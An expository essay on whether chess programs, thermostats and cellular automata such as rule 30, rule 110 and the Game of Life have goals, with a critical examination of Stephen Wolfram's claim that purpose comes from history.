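# Do computers and cellular automata have goals?

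## What would it mean for a computer or a cellular automaton to have a goal?

People who play chess against a computer often talk about the program as they would about a human opponent. Poplog's *The Intentional Stance*, a teaching text on the philosophy of artificial intelligence, describes a player who concludes that the machine "obviously wants to trap me into exposing my queen". People also talk this way about far simpler computing systems, including cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step under one fixed rule, with each cell's change depending only on nearby cells. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree about when such talk describes something about the system and when it only projects human motives onto it. Part of the disagreement is over the word "goal", which has several meanings.

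### Inside the chess program

The remark about the queen has a definite mechanism behind it. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, described an early design for a chess program in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). The program scores a position by adding up its pieces: 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or a knight, and 1 for a pawn. It subtracts the opponent's pieces and makes small corrections for weak pawns and freedom of movement. For each possible move, it checks the opponent's replies and finds the one that leaves the lowest score. It then plays the move whose lowest score is highest. In Shannon's small example, three moves have worst cases of +1, −7 and −6, so the program plays the first.

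Suppose a move leaves the queen open to capture. One of the opponent's replies then lowers the program's score by 9 points, so the move has a poor worst case and the program plays something else. To an onlooker, the program is guarding its queen, though it contains no instruction to guard anything. It stops guarding the queen when the arithmetic favors a sacrifice. Shannon gave the king a value of 200, more than everything else in the formula could add up to, so the program gives up its queen if the search finds that doing so wins the king.

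A programmer could also build protection of the queen directly into the scoring formula. *Chess* (Cafiero, 2026), a set of course notes that uses the same piece values, lists unprotected pieces among the other things a formula might count. So two programs might guard their queens equally well, one because its formula has an explicit term for this and the other because of search alone. An opponent who saw only the moves could say of either program that it wants to protect its queen.

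### Cellular automata

A chess program has a human game built into it, so it is hard to separate what the machine contributes from what we do. Cellular automata have far less human content built in. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer who has studied them since the 1980s, argues that purpose comes from a system's history and not from its computation. His first example, from *A New Kind of Science* (2002), is a line of cells, each black or white. At every step, all the cells update at once, and each takes a new colour that depends only on its own colour and those of its two immediate neighbours.

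Under rule 254 a cell turns black if it or either neighbour was black. With 1 for black and 0 for white, a single black cell grows like this:

```
step 0    0 0 0 1 0 0 0
step 1    0 0 1 1 1 0 0
step 2    0 1 1 1 1 1 0
```

The black region gains one cell on each side at every step. Anyone who has read the rule can explain this growth without saying that the region is trying to fill the line.

Rule 30 is barely longer. The new colour of a cell is left XOR (centre OR right), where OR gives 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one of them is. Again start from one black cell. At the first step the cell to its left has white on its left, is white itself and has black on its right: 0 XOR (0 OR 1) = 1, so it turns black. The original cell and the one to its right also come out black. At the second step the middle cell has black on both sides and is black itself,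 so 1 XOR (1 OR 1) = 0, and it turns white. The first rows, which agree with those in MathWorld's *Rule 30*, are:

```
step 0            1
step 1          1 1 1
step 2        1 1 0 0 1
step 3      1 1 0 1 1 1 1
step 4    1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

Each rule is named after a binary number. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and the outcomes for all eight, listed from 111 down to 000, give the digits of that number. For example, 00011110 is 30, and 11111110 is 254.

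Rule 254's pattern is predictable forever, but no one has found an easy way to predict rule 30's. Although nothing in rule 30 or its starting row suggests disorder, Wolfram reports that the column of colours directly below the first black cell does not repeat in its first million steps and passed every test of randomness he tried.

The best-known cellular automaton is the Game of Life, devised by the Cambridge mathematician John Conway. Gardner (1970), in *The Game of Life, Part I*, introduced it to the readers of *Scientific American*. Each cell on its flat grid has eight neighbours and is either live or dead. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live; otherwise it dies. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life. LifeWiki's *Conway's Game of Life* describes it as a zero-player game because, once somebody has chosen the starting pattern, each generation follows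 from the one before.

Some patterns freeze, some blink, and a few travel. The smallest traveller is the glider, five live cells that go through this cycle:

```
step 0    step 1    step 2    step 3    step 4
. # . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .
. . # .   # . # .   . . # .   . # . .   . . # .
# # # .   . # # .   # . # .   . . # #   . . . #
. . . .   . # . .   . # # .   . # # .   . # # #
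```

At every step two cells die and two come to life. After four steps the original shape reappears one cell further down and one further to the right, and the cycle begins again. The pattern travels across a grid of fixed cells, roughly as a wave crosses a stadium while the spectators stay at their seats.

It is hard to describe patterns in the Game of Life without using words we apply to animals. Enthusiasts call one seven-cell pattern an "eater" because it absorbs a glider that runs into it and then returns to its original shape. Gardner also describes an endless field of small blocks into which an experimenter drops one extra live cell, a "virus". In one position, the extra cell disappears and the field returns to its original pattern after two steps. In another, a zone of destruction spreads outwards, probably without end. "Repairs itself" fits the first outcome, but anyone who describes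 the field that way must also explain what it was doing in the second, since both outcomes follow from the same rule.

The computer scientist Alvy Ray Smith designed a cellular automaton that recognises palindromes, words that read the same in both directions. The letters' colours travel left and right along a line of cells, and a dot appears in a cell where two matching colours collide. Smith says that each dotted cell at first "thinks it is at the center of a palindrome", until mismatched colours remove the dots from the wrong cells. Gardner, who reports this description, notes that Smith is speaking anthropomorphically. "Thinks" is useful shorthand here for a process that determines whether a dot stays or disappears.

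### Programs and universal computation

Shannon describes a program as a sequence of elementary orders to a machine whose memory consists of numbered boxes. One order tells the machine to add the contents of boxes 372 and 451 and put the sum in box 133. Another tells it to compare the numbers in two boxes and go on to the next order if the first is larger, or otherwise jump to the order in box 345. The whole chess program consists of long chains of such steps. The orders are stored in boxes, like the numbers. A computer that keeps its instructions in memory with its data is called a stored-program computer, and people can give it a different job by changing the contents of its memory, without rewiring it.

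Universal computation is the ability of one system, given the right starting state, to carry out any computation that any computer can. The standard model of it is the Turing machine, an idealised device. Ordinary computers also have this ability, apart from the limits of their memory, and so do some cellular automata. In *A Universal Cellular Automaton*, a section of the same book, Wolfram shows one automaton imitating rule 254. A block of 20 cells represents each cell of rule 254 and encodes both that cell's colour and the rule for changing it. When Wolfram encodes rule 30 in the blocks of the starting row instead, the automaton imitates rule 30 without any change to its own rule, so the starting row acts like a program in a computer's memory.

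The Game of Life has this ability as well. Conway and William Gosper, a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, independently proved it by using gliders in place of the electrical pulses in a computer. Gardner points out that a stream of gliders with gaps in the right places could spell out the digits of pi, though very inefficiently. A large enough grid could also run Shannon's chess program. The opponent's remark about the queen would then be about a grid of live and dead cells that follow only Conway's rules.

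### Four things that "goal" can mean

A thermostat is a switch that turns the heating on when a room is colder than the setting and off when it is warmer, so the result of its action feeds back into what it does next. Does it have the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees? That could mean at least four different questions, which can have different answers for the same thermostat.

A computer certainly has an assigned purpose, which is what its maker or user wants it for. A thermostat still in its box has one, although it does nothing. If an electrician wires it backwards, so that it heats a warm room and leaves a cold one alone, its purpose stays the same even though the room drifts away from the target temperature. A system can also be given a purpose later. Wolfram recalls that most of the automata in his book originally came from his study of the simplest possible rules, and that he did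 not at first think of them as serving any purpose. Yet according to MathWorld, versions of Mathematica, his company's mathematical software, before 6.0 used rule 30 to generate random numbers. This gave rule 30 a purpose without changing how its cells behaved.

Goal-directed behaviour tends towards one end state from many starting points and despite disturbances. A working thermostat brings a room to its set temperature on cold and mild mornings, even after someone opens a window. In 1914 the inventor Torres y Quevedo built a machine that played king and rook against a lone king and, according to Shannon, forced checkmate in a few moves however its human opponent played. Such behaviour does not need a maker with a plan. Suppose a strip of metal in a scrapheap happens to bend in the cold, touches a live wire and switches on a discarded heater, then bends back as the air warms. The heap would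 hold its temperature even though nobody intended it to do anything.

A system has a goal of its own if the goal belongs to the system and doesn't come from a maker, a user or an observer. An ordinary thermostat seems a weak candidate. If we turn its dial from 20 to 15, it regulates to 15 just as reliably, and the target is only ever the number we chose. The scrapheap is a harder case because nobody chose its temperature. One might say that this temperature is its own goal, or that it has no goal and merely settles somewhere. Which answer is right depends on what makes a goal belong to a system, and that is the main point in dispute.

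Motivation is a further condition, a state that moves a system towards an end that matters to the system itself. A thirsty person in a locked room is motivated to get water even if nothing they do leads to it, so motivation can exist without goal-directed behaviour. A thermostat seems to have goal-directed behaviour without motivation, since as far as anyone has reason to think, a freezing room is no worse for it than a warm one. It is less clear how motivation relates to having a goal of one's own. One could hold that an oak has ends of its own, such as growing towards the light, and still deny that anything matters to the oak.

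People move easily between these meanings in ordinary speech. Shannon calls checkmate the "ultimate goal", and in his paper it is the goal of the problem he has set the machine. The philosopher Daniel Dennett goes further in *Intentional Systems* (1971). He supposes that certain goals direct a chess computer, then calls it "a small step" to speak of those goals as the computer's desires, adding that the choice of word makes no difference to predicting its moves. He may well be right about prediction, but "desire" ordinarily suggests motivation. The prediction relies on the program's success at chess, which establishes goal-directed behaviour at most. If people attribute desires to the machine only because of how they themselves think, regardless of what the machine is like, they are engaging in anthropomorphic projection.

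### Purpose in the history of science

Worries about projection are much older than computers. Wolfram Science's *Teleology*, a historical note to Wolfram's book, traces them through the study of nature. Around 400 BC, Socrates and Plato discussed the idea that a single mind had arranged natural things for the best. About fifty years later, Aristotle claimed that a full explanation of anything includes its purpose, or final cause (*telos*). For natural things, he often took this to be the form they end up with, such as the oak that an acorn grows into. Explaining behaviour by the end it serves is still called teleological explanation.

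In the 1600s, mathematical science turned from explaining behaviour by its purpose to mechanistic explanation, which accounts for behaviour by the rules and prior states that produce it. Scientists no longer said that a stone falls in order to reach its proper place. In the mid-1700s David Hume went further and argued that we have no basis for ascribing purposes to natural systems of any kind. Immanuel Kant replied in the 1790s that we cannot know whether nature contains purposes, but we often cannot avoid thinking as if it did. Many people continued to see a designer's purpose in living things, because eyes and wings looked so well made.

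Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection removed the need for that designer. If organisms vary, pass on their variations and leave different numbers of offspring, useful organs can build up without anyone intending them. But biologists still say that the heart is for pumping blood, and Wolfram Science notes that Darwinism brought back a notion of purpose in the form of optimal fitness. This is Wolfram's own account, and it leads up to a claim that his methods go further than traditional science in getting rid of purpose. Even so, it reports that purpose was widely discussed again in the social sciences by the mid-1900s and had never entirely disappeared from physics.

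Physics is a surprising case because of the principle of least action, which dates from the mid-1700s. The action of a moving body is its kinetic energy minus its potential energy, added up over the time of the journey. Of all the paths the body might take between two fixed points in a fixed time, the real path is one for which small changes leave the action the same to first order. In simple cases, it is the path with the least action. For example, suppose a ball of mass m leaves a hand and falls back into it after a time T, and its height at time t has the form x = a·t·(T − t), where a sets how high the ball goes. The action for the flight is (mT³/6)(a² − ga), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. This is smallest when a = g/2, which gives the path a thrown ball follows.

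So one can say that the ball takes its path in order to keep the action low, and there is some mathematical justification for this, because the calculation uses the end of the journey to determine the middle. But Newton's law gives the same path without referring to the end, using the ball's downward acceleration of g at each instant. Wolfram Science says that whenever a physical system satisfies an implicit equation of this sort, one can regard the constraint as a kind of purpose. If that were enough for a goal, every thrown ball would have one. The fact that a system can be described in terms of a purpose therefore doesn't by itself distinguish the chess program from the ball. It doesn't distinguish rule 30 from the ball either, since Wolfram is willing to describe rule 30 either as achieving a sophisticated computation or by its mechanism alone.

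### Six systems to compare

Any account of goals has to deal with systems that show some signs of having a goal but lack others. Rule 30 does something useful that nobody designed it to do. A glider in the Game of Life keeps its shape and heading across empty space, which looks a little like persistence, but two gliders on the right collision course destroy each other in four steps. A thermostat does correct for disturbances, but somebody else chose the temperature it maintains.

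A sorting program falls somewhere between the automata and the chess program. A very simple one compares neighbouring numbers and swaps any pair in the wrong order, so 3 1 2 becomes 1 3 2 and then 1 2 3. Its instructions cover only pairs and don't describe the sorted list, although every run ends with one. The chess program, by contrast, scores positions that have not yet arisen and uses the scores to choose its move, so at least something inside it represents possible outcomes.

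A gut bacterium such as *E. coli* swims in a straight line for a moment, tumbles into a random new direction, and swims again. It tumbles less often when the concentration of sugar around it is rising, so on the whole it drifts towards food. This procedure is hardly more elaborate than the thermostat's. But no engineer gave the bacterium its task. Its ancestors were the ones that found enough food to divide, and it dies if it goes too long without food.

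## Why does Wolfram say that purpose comes from history?

The clearest difference between the gut bacterium and the thermostat lies in their past. Wolfram thinks that the past matters in this way wherever people speak of purpose. In *A New Kind of Science* he asks how we could tell whether a signal from space, or a cellular automaton that we happened to come across, served a purpose. He answers that the computation alone could never tell us, and he has come back to the question in several talks and essays since. Put in order, his argument has five steps:

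1. Almost all processes that are not obviously simple perform computations of equal sophistication. This puts brains, the weather and small programs such as rule 30 on a level.
2. We can describe what any system does either by its mechanism or by a purpose that it achieves.
3. In practice, we speak of purpose when that description seems simpler to us than the mechanism.
4. Which description seems simpler depends on the framework of ideas that the observer already has.
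5. So there is no purpose in the abstract, and what marks human goals is the particular history, biological and cultural, that they come from.

### Brains, clouds and stars

Wolfram's argument starts from his Principle of Computational Equivalence, a hypothesis about processes that are not obviously simple. In *AI & The Future Of Civilization*, a conversation on the website Edge, Wolfram (2016) uses it to defend the saying that "the weather has a mind of its own." A brain takes in information, computes something and causes an action. A cloud responds to the temperatures around it, and we can describe that as a computation too. He once assumed that brains, after so much evolution, did far more sophisticated computing than moving air, but he changed his mind when he found that even tiny programs could do very sophisticated things.

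Wolfram (2019), in *Mining the Computational Universe*, says the principle gains support one system at a time, as people show that a particular automaton or Turing machine is universal. Even if the weather can perform any computation, it may not ordinarily do anything like a brain's work. But the argument uses the principle only to rule out one explanation, that people have goals because their brains compute something more sophisticated than clouds do. Someone who rejected the principle would still have to explain why greater sophistication should give a system goals.

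In *Showing Off to the Universe*, an essay about what to put on beacons that aliens might find, Wolfram (2018) applies the two kinds of description from the thrown-ball example to the night sky. The arrangement of the stars maximises or minimises some quantity in the equations for matter and gravity, so in a sense that is a purpose the stars achieve. He answers the objection that this is just physics by pointing out that people run on physics too. Likewise, we can say that the weather is trying to even out the temperatures of two places. He sees no meaningful way to say, without "some larger cultural story", whether the weather really has that aim.

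Even if both descriptions are always available, we use one for the chess program and the other for the ball, which Wolfram treats as a matter of habit. He says people tend to speak of purpose whenever the constraint is simple, even for physical systems that settle into low-energy states. Dennett's criterion is similar but emphasizes successful prediction. Wolfram adds that a purposeful description, even a useful one, doesn't show that anybody created the system for that purpose.

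### Simple to whom?

Rules 110 and 30 show how much the appearance of purpose depends on the observer. Rule 110 also works on a line of black and white cells, but its pattern settles into a regular background, and small persistent structures move across it and collide. Wolfram says that this local coherence reminds people of engineering or of purposeful human activity. Rule 30 gives no such impression, and people tend to assume that it is too incoherent to achieve anything, but it served a purpose once somebody needed random numbers.

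Wolfram makes the same point with the digits of pi. Anyone who has learned some geometry can tell that a machine printing 3.14159… is working out the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter. But he suggests that the digits normally have no simple description outside traditional mathematics, so an observer without that background would be unlikely to see a meaningful purpose in producing them. Similarly, he says that generating the column of colours below the first cell of rule 30 could look like a purpose only to someone working within the framework of Wolfram's book.

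Some historical evidence supports this. Wolfram reports that art history books reproduced nested patterns from the 1200s for hundreds of years, but nobody paid attention to the nesting until fractals became a familiar idea and gave people a way to talk about it.

Still, the dependence on a framework has limits. Suppose we measure a sequence's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that translates one general-purpose programming language into another has a fixed length, so changing the language can change the measure by at most a fixed amount, however long the sequence is. A million digits of pi therefore count as simple in every such language, and aliens who had computers but no interest in circles could in principle discover that. Most of Wolfram's point still holds, because descriptions of a purpose and of a mechanism are usually both short,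 and a fixed difference can easily change which one we choose.

Wolfram's argument ends with human goals, and his favourite example is the treadmill. A thousand years ago, he says, the idea that people would one day spend an hour walking on one would have sounded crazy. It makes sense to us because of what we know about health and because few of us now spend the day finding food. He concludes that "purpose is something that comes from history." The example shows that people get particular goals from their time and place, and that strangers may not understand those goals. But a person walking on a treadmill for her health has that goal whether or not a medieval visitor could make sense of it.

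### The minimality test

Even if behaviour can't prove that somebody made a system for a purpose, it might support a guess. Wolfram proposes checking whether the system does much that has nothing to do with the supposed purpose. For example, rules 254 and 30 both produce a pattern that expands evenly. Rule 254 does nothing else, whereas rule 30 also fills the space between the pattern's edges with elaborate detail that is irrelevant to the expansion. If somebody set up one of them to make an expanding pattern, it was more plausibly rule 254. In the strict form of the test, a system counts as made for a purpose if it is the minimal system that achieves that purpose.

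The test can't start until someone suggests a purpose. Rule 30, for example, does nothing superfluous if its purpose is to produce rule 30's pattern. Wolfram notes that one can look for the simplest automaton that produces any given sequence of cells, useful or not. In the 2016 conversation he mentions a fork with elaborate ornament. The ornament is irrelevant to eating, but somebody may have added it to affect how the diner feels. To decide which features could reasonably count as purposes, Wolfram has to fall back on what has a simple description in the observer's framework, even though the test was supposed to help with that decision.

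He tries it out on automata that double the width of a pattern, so that a row of *n* coloured cells becomes a row of 2*n*. One works as a traditional engineer might have designed it. A signal runs to the right-hand end of the row, adds a cell there and runs back to start the next trip. After the last trip, another signal sweeps across, turns every cell the same colour and adds the final cell. This automaton needs six colours and, by Wolfram's formula, takes 2*n*² + *n* steps, or 210 for a row of ten. Another automaton, with four colours, sends out several signals at once and takes 3*n* steps, or 30 for the same row.

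Wolfram then in effect searched all 7,625,597,484,987 rules that use three colours, and found 4,277 that double their input, about one in 1.8 billion. The fastest takes 3*n* − 1 steps, so 29 for a row of ten. Here it doubles a row of three. The background is 0, and a 2 marks the right-hand end of the input:

```
step 0    1 1 2 0 0 0
step 1    1 2 1 1 0 0
step 2    2 2 0 1 0 0
step 3    1 0 1 2 0 0
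step 4    2 0 2 1 1 0
step 5    1 1 1 0 1 0
step 6    1 1 1 0 2 0
step 7    1 1 1 1 1 1
```

After that nothing changes. (The table has eight rows because Wolfram's formulas count the starting row as a step.) Few people who saw only the middle rows would guess the outcome. Wolfram remarks that some of these rules look more like systems that occur in nature than like artefacts, yet they need fewer colours than the engineered one. The test therefore favours the automata that look least designed. He acknowledges that a search for the fewest colours, the fewest steps or some other optimum could pick out different rules.

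Finite evidence also makes it hard to infer a purpose from behaviour. Wolfram found a three-colour rule that seems to double its input but first fails on a row of 24 cells. Someone who had tested every width up to 23 would have no reason to doubt that the rule doubled its input, and might already have decided that somebody built it to do so.

Wolfram concedes that essentially all our existing technology fails the test. His example is the CPU, the chip that carries out a computer's instructions, which he says is certainly not the minimal device for what it does. Engineers normally build things from parts whose behaviour they can foresee, and they inherit many of those parts from earlier machines. The six-colour automaton is wasteful for much the same reason. Wolfram expects more advanced technology to come closer to the minimum, but the test is not much use yet because it excludes nearly everything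 people have made on purpose.

The test can also suggest purpose where there is none. Wolfram points out that any procedure for finding minimal rules could occur in nature without purpose or intelligence, and he thinks this is not all that unlikely for a plain exhaustive search like his own. Passing the test can make design more probable but doesn't prove it.

### Pulsars, cogs and a box of souls

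In practice, we recognise purpose in objects because they resemble things we already know. The Antikythera device, a geared instrument about two thousand years old, was recovered from a shipwreck as what Wolfram calls a "lump of gunk". In his account, somebody dropped the lump and it broke in two, revealing cogs. People could tell immediately that it had been made for a purpose, without asking whether the mechanism was minimal, because cogs were familiar from the history of human engineering.

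Pulsars also misled people, by making a natural process look purposeful. When astronomers picked up very regular radio pulses, they first asked whether they had found a beacon, but the source was a rotating neutron star. Wolfram wouldn't accept even a pulsar that transmitted the prime numbers as proof of purpose, because he once made up a small cellular automaton that produces primes from something bouncing around inside it.

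Wolfram also gives more everyday examples. As a child in Sicily, he picked up an odd object on a beach and took it to an archaeology museum, where the staff told him it was obviously natural. Staff at the natural history museum told him it was an artefact. Later he looked into large circles that are visible from space. One in New Zealand, 12 miles across, is the boundary of a national park, where trees were cut down only outside the park. Similar circles in Mauritania and Quebec formed naturally.

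These cases support his claim that regular shapes and signals are poor evidence of purpose when we know nothing about their background. But most of them also have a right answer, which somebody eventually found by learning how the thing arose. The New Zealand circle is a park boundary, and the pulsar is not a beacon.

At the end of the same 2016 conversation, Wolfram imagines a box containing a trillion uploaded human minds, with a rock beside it. Electrons move in complicated ways in both, and he finds no abstract difference between them except that the details of what happens in the box come from the long history of our civilisation. Similarly, he says that an artificial intelligence in a box on a desk might think as well as any brain but would lack our goals, because those come from our particular biology, psychology and culture. "An AI on its own does not have a goal", he says, though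 a builder or a user can give it one. He also says that he considers the questions of when a thing has a purpose or is intelligent still unanswered.

### Has Wolfram changed his view?

In the discussion after his 2019 talk, Wolfram called nature "an example of computation without goals". Neil Gershenfeld, a physicist, agreed that nature has extremal principles and no goals. Wolfram then said that we can explain almost anything by purpose or by mechanism, that the choice is often about "the economy of explanation", and that nothing has only a mechanism. Taken literally, this implies that nature has purposes too, which contradicts his earlier remark. The two remarks are consistent if he meant first that nature has no goals of its own, and then that anyone can describe anything as having a purpose. Wolfram doesn't separate these meanings in the discussion, although his argument depends on the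 distinction.

Wolfram (2023) keeps the main claim in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, an essay prompted by the arrival of ChatGPT. He argues that once somebody sets a computing system in motion, it just follows its rules, and its direction has to come from outside. Human goals come from a "web of history" that includes both evolution and culture. A machine would have to share other aspects of being human, such as moving around and being mortal, to take part in that web, so purely digital AIs will have to get their goals from outside, at least as far as we are concerned. He adds that a "civilization of AIs" will one day form its own web of history, although we may then be unable to describe what happens in it in terms of goals we recognise.

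Wolfram also suggests that AIs could inherit a "drive to win" from us, since we are products of a long evolutionary struggle. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that an AI on its own has no goal. That claim fits an untrained neural network, but Wolfram says in the same essay that ChatGPT is interesting because of the human material in its training. That material is a record of human history, so if history supplies goals, a network trained on it may have acquired some of them. Wolfram could answer that learning from the record of a struggle is different from living through one, and his remarks about mortality suggest this view. He would then need another explanation of how the drive to win gets passed on.

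Wolfram comes closer to changing his mind in *What's Special about Life?*, an essay from November 2025. He evolved cellular automata towards chosen targets, and concludes that adaptation to a simple purpose leaves a general trace in a system's detailed workings, more or less whatever the purpose is. The trace consists of small, identifiable mechanisms amid behaviour that is otherwise hard to predict. In 2002 he had found no abstract sign of purpose that he trusted, and this trace looks like a candidate. However, it would show that adaptation had shaped the system, which is again a fact about the system's history. Plain mechanism can also exist without adaptation, as it does in rule 254. So Wolfram is now more hopeful that purpose leaves marks we can detect, but he still holds that it comes from history.

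### Which history?

Wolfram says the rock also has a past, its geological history, "but it's not the particular history of our civilization." If by history he meant only a causal past, which everything has, there would be as much reason to attribute purpose to the rock as to the box of souls.

Perhaps he means a past that nobody could have skipped, but that wouldn't distinguish our history from the history of many natural processes. He often appeals to computational irreducibility, which means that the only way to find out what a process will do is to go through its steps. If we could jump to the end, he says, history would be in some sense pointless, so irreducibility may make our history worth living through. But the Principle of Computational Equivalence leads him to expect irreducibility in the weather and in many other natural processes too, probably including some of those that made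 the rock.

Wolfram could also mean only human history. That would exclude the rock, but only by definition, and it would exclude the bacterium too. His remarks on extraterrestrials suggest a milder reading. He concludes that the difficulty is finding systems whose details are similar enough to ours for us to recognise what they do as intelligent. If he means the same about purpose, a shared history explains which purposes we can recognise, but leaves open which other systems have purposes that we would miss.

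Wolfram traces many human purposes to scarcity, including the scarcity of time in a limited life. When the political scientist Robert Axelrod objected in 2019 that evolution gives us a reason to want good health, Wolfram accepted that one purpose is "certainly there", because whatever doesn't exist can't have a purpose. But he added that some people have thought it more important to die well. One could build on his concession and say that goals come from a past in which some things lasted and others vanished because of what they did. Hard rocks outlast soft ones, though, so the account would need more than survival, perhaps offspring that inherit whatever worked.

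That would give a reason to treat the bacterium differently from the rock without mentioning human beings. But it would also be an abstract account of purpose that we could apply to aliens and automata whose history had nothing to do with ours. Wolfram says that no such account exists, and it's hard to see how he could keep that claim and also say what kind of history produces goals.

### Recognising design and having a goal

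Whether a system was designed for a purpose depends on its history. Suppose an engineer picks the fast three-colour rule in order to double rows of cells, and the same rule arises somewhere in nature by chance. The two systems behave identically, but only the engineer's has an assigned purpose, because the engineer chose the rule for that task.

Goal-directed behaviour depends on what a system does now. If we change the third cell in the finished row of six 1s to 0, the rule leaves the row as 1 1 0 1 1 1 permanently. No three-colour rule doubles a row in fewer steps, but this one doesn't restore the row after a disturbance. A thermostat fails the minimality test, as does the rest of our technology, but its behaviour is goal-directed. We therefore can't use a criterion for recognising design to determine whether a system's behaviour is goal-directed.

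It is less clear what the argument shows about a system's own goals. In 2002 Wolfram claimed that we can never tell for sure, just by looking at a system, whether somebody created it with a purpose in mind. By 2016 he was saying that there is no meaningful abstract notion of purpose. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because somebody either made the object from the beach or didn't, even though two museums disagreed about it.

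Wolfram needs the idea that purpose is only a way of describing things, which we choose when it seems simpler, to get from one claim to the other. But that idea also applies to people. A thirsty woman's wish for water would then be a convenient description of what her brain is doing, more convenient in some frameworks than in others, and her history would explain her behaviour without giving her a goal in any further sense. If her wish is more than that, then at least one system has a goal whatever framework the observer uses, and we can ask what about her gives her one.

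## Does universal computation put goals everywhere or nowhere?

Whether a system has a goal doesn't depend only on how sophisticated its computation is, even if every claim about universality is true. The computing that the thirsty woman's brain does might be one thing that gives her a goal. But if Wolfram is right that clouds and small programs compute just as capably, two opposite conclusions seem to follow. Perhaps everything has goals as much as we do, because a cloud has whatever it is in us that produces them. Or perhaps nothing has goals, because a brain only does what a cloud does, and hardly anyone believes that a cloud wants anything. Both arguments wrongly assume that only the sophistication of the computation matters.

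### Theorems and conjectures

The firmest result about very simple automata is that rule 110 is universal, which Matthew Cook proved in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* (2004). Under this rule, a cell turns black if it or its right-hand neighbour was black, unless the cell and both its neighbours were black, in which case it turns white.

Cook showed that rule 110 can imitate a cyclic tag system, and a chain of further imitations leads from there to any Turing machine. A cyclic tag system has a string of 0s and 1s and a fixed list of words that it uses in rotation. At each step it deletes the first symbol of the string. If that symbol was a 1, it also adds the current word to the end. Here is a run with the words 10 and 0, starting from the string 11:

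```
string     current word
11         10
110        0
100        10
0010       0
010        10
10         0
00         10
0          0
(empty)
```

In Cook's construction, widely spaced structures that stay in one place represent the string. Groups of moving structures bring in the words from the right, and each word gets through or disappears depending on the symbol its group meets. Other structures arrive from the left and fix the new symbols in place. Both supplies must be endless, so the starting row has to repeat carefully chosen patterns forever in both directions. If rule 110 starts from a single black cell instead, it produces a few thousand steps of complicated collisions and then settles into a fairly regular pattern.

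Nobody seems to have proved that rule 30 is universal. Wolfram expects it to be, but proofs of this kind usually rely on persistent structures that carry information, and nobody has found suitable ones in rule 30. Even much simpler questions about it have been hard to answer. In 2019 Wolfram offered prizes for answering three of them, including whether the column of colours below the first black cell ever starts to repeat.

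Mathematicians know that two neighbouring columns can't both repeat. Because of the XOR in the rule, two neighbouring columns determine the column to their left, which helps to determine the next, and so on. If the first two repeated, all the columns to their left would repeat with the same period. But a column far enough to the left stays white for longer than that period before the pattern reaches it, so it would have to stay white forever, and it doesn't. This result is far from a proof that the rule is universal.

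The Principle of Computational Equivalence goes far beyond what Cook proved. It covers almost all processes that are not obviously simple, but neither "almost all" nor "obviously simple" has an exact definition, so the principle can't yet be proved. There are also known exceptions to the idea that computation is either simple or universal. In the 1950s Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently constructed problems of intermediate difficulty. No program can solve them in general, but they are easier than the corresponding problems about universal machines, because even a machine given all their answers could not work out which programs eventually stop. Wolfram regards such examples as contrived and argues that universal computation takes place inside the constructions anyway. The principle allows for exceptions, but how rare they are in nature is an open question.

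### Kurzweil's insects

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on the future of technology, objected that complex automata "do not evolve into, say, insects or humans, or Chopin preludes." He was discussing what Wolfram calls class 4 automata, which combine order and disorder and produce moving structures, as rule 110 does.

An interviewer from the Argentine newspaper *Clarín* asked whether this damaged the Principle of Computational Equivalence. Wolfram (2005), in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, replied that class 4 automata can make surprisingly good music. He added that whenever he thinks such systems can't do something, he turns out to be wrong because he hasn't imagined how they would do it. He expected technology with very simple rules to do remarkably sophisticated things over the next few decades, until the principle would "seem almost obvious."

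Wolfram's answer is an appeal to experience and a forecast. He has watched more automata than almost anyone, so his experience deserves some weight, but he gives no argument that Kurzweil would have to accept. The music partly answers Kurzweil's example of the preludes but doesn't address his example of the insects.

Cook's proof made a stronger reply possible. If any computer could simulate the evolution of insects, rule 110 could too, given the right starting row. But this probably wouldn't have satisfied Kurzweil either, because he was asking what automata turn into when we leave them to run. Cook's proof shows only what rule 110 could do if somebody first arranged an endless row of cells.

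### Capacity and the program that is running

Suppose three Game of Life grids all follow Conway's rule, which is universal. The first is empty and will stay empty forever. The second contains one glider, which will keep travelling. The third is enormous, and its live cells are arranged to run Shannon's chess program. Only the third grid contains anything that compares chess moves. To tell which grid is guarding its queen, we would need to look at the patterns of cells, because the rule is the same in all three.

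A universal rule can run a goal-seeking program, but it may not be running one now. Universality therefore doesn't imply that everything has goals or that nothing does. If a cloud is universal but has no goal, then universality isn't enough for a goal, and a brain may still have one because of the particular things it computes.

Universality isn't necessary for goal-directed behaviour either. A thermostat has two states, on and off, and can't run a chess program however we set it. Torres y Quevedo's machine could play only one kind of endgame, but it reliably reached checkmate.

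Wolfram could object that the empty grid is irrelevant because his principle excludes obviously simple behaviour. He also claims that other processes actually perform equally sophisticated computations, not just that they could. This objection is fair, but equally sophisticated computations can still have very different results. Suppose we change the last instruction of Shannon's program so that it plays the move with the lowest worst case instead of the highest. The altered program examines the same positions and does the same additions, so its computing is exactly as sophisticated as before. But over a whole game it would tend to give away its queen, which the original program would tend to protect.

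### Sophistication without control

Rules 254 and 30 separate these two properties even more clearly. When rule 254 runs on a ring of ten cells, all of the 1,024 possible starting patterns except the completely white one turn completely black within five steps. If we then turn a few cells white, they soon turn black again. In this limited sense, rule 254 reliably controls the outcome, although its computation is very simple.

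Rule 30 does the opposite on an endless line. If two rows differ in a single cell, the cell just to the right of it has the altered cell as its left neighbour, while the other two colours in its rule are unchanged. XOR gives a different answer whenever exactly one of its inputs changes, so at the next step the two rows differ one cell further right. The same happens at every later step, so rule 30 can never completely undo even a one-cell change, however sophisticated its computation may be.

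Something inside rule 30 might still pursue a target. If rule 30 is universal, some starting row would simulate a thermostat and the room it heats. After a simulated window opened, the simulated temperature would return to 20 degrees, while other cells kept traces of the disturbance. Real thermostats also leave traces, such as the extra fuel the boiler burnt. Whether rule 30 brings anything back to a target therefore depends on the program encoded in its cells and on which features of the pattern we track.

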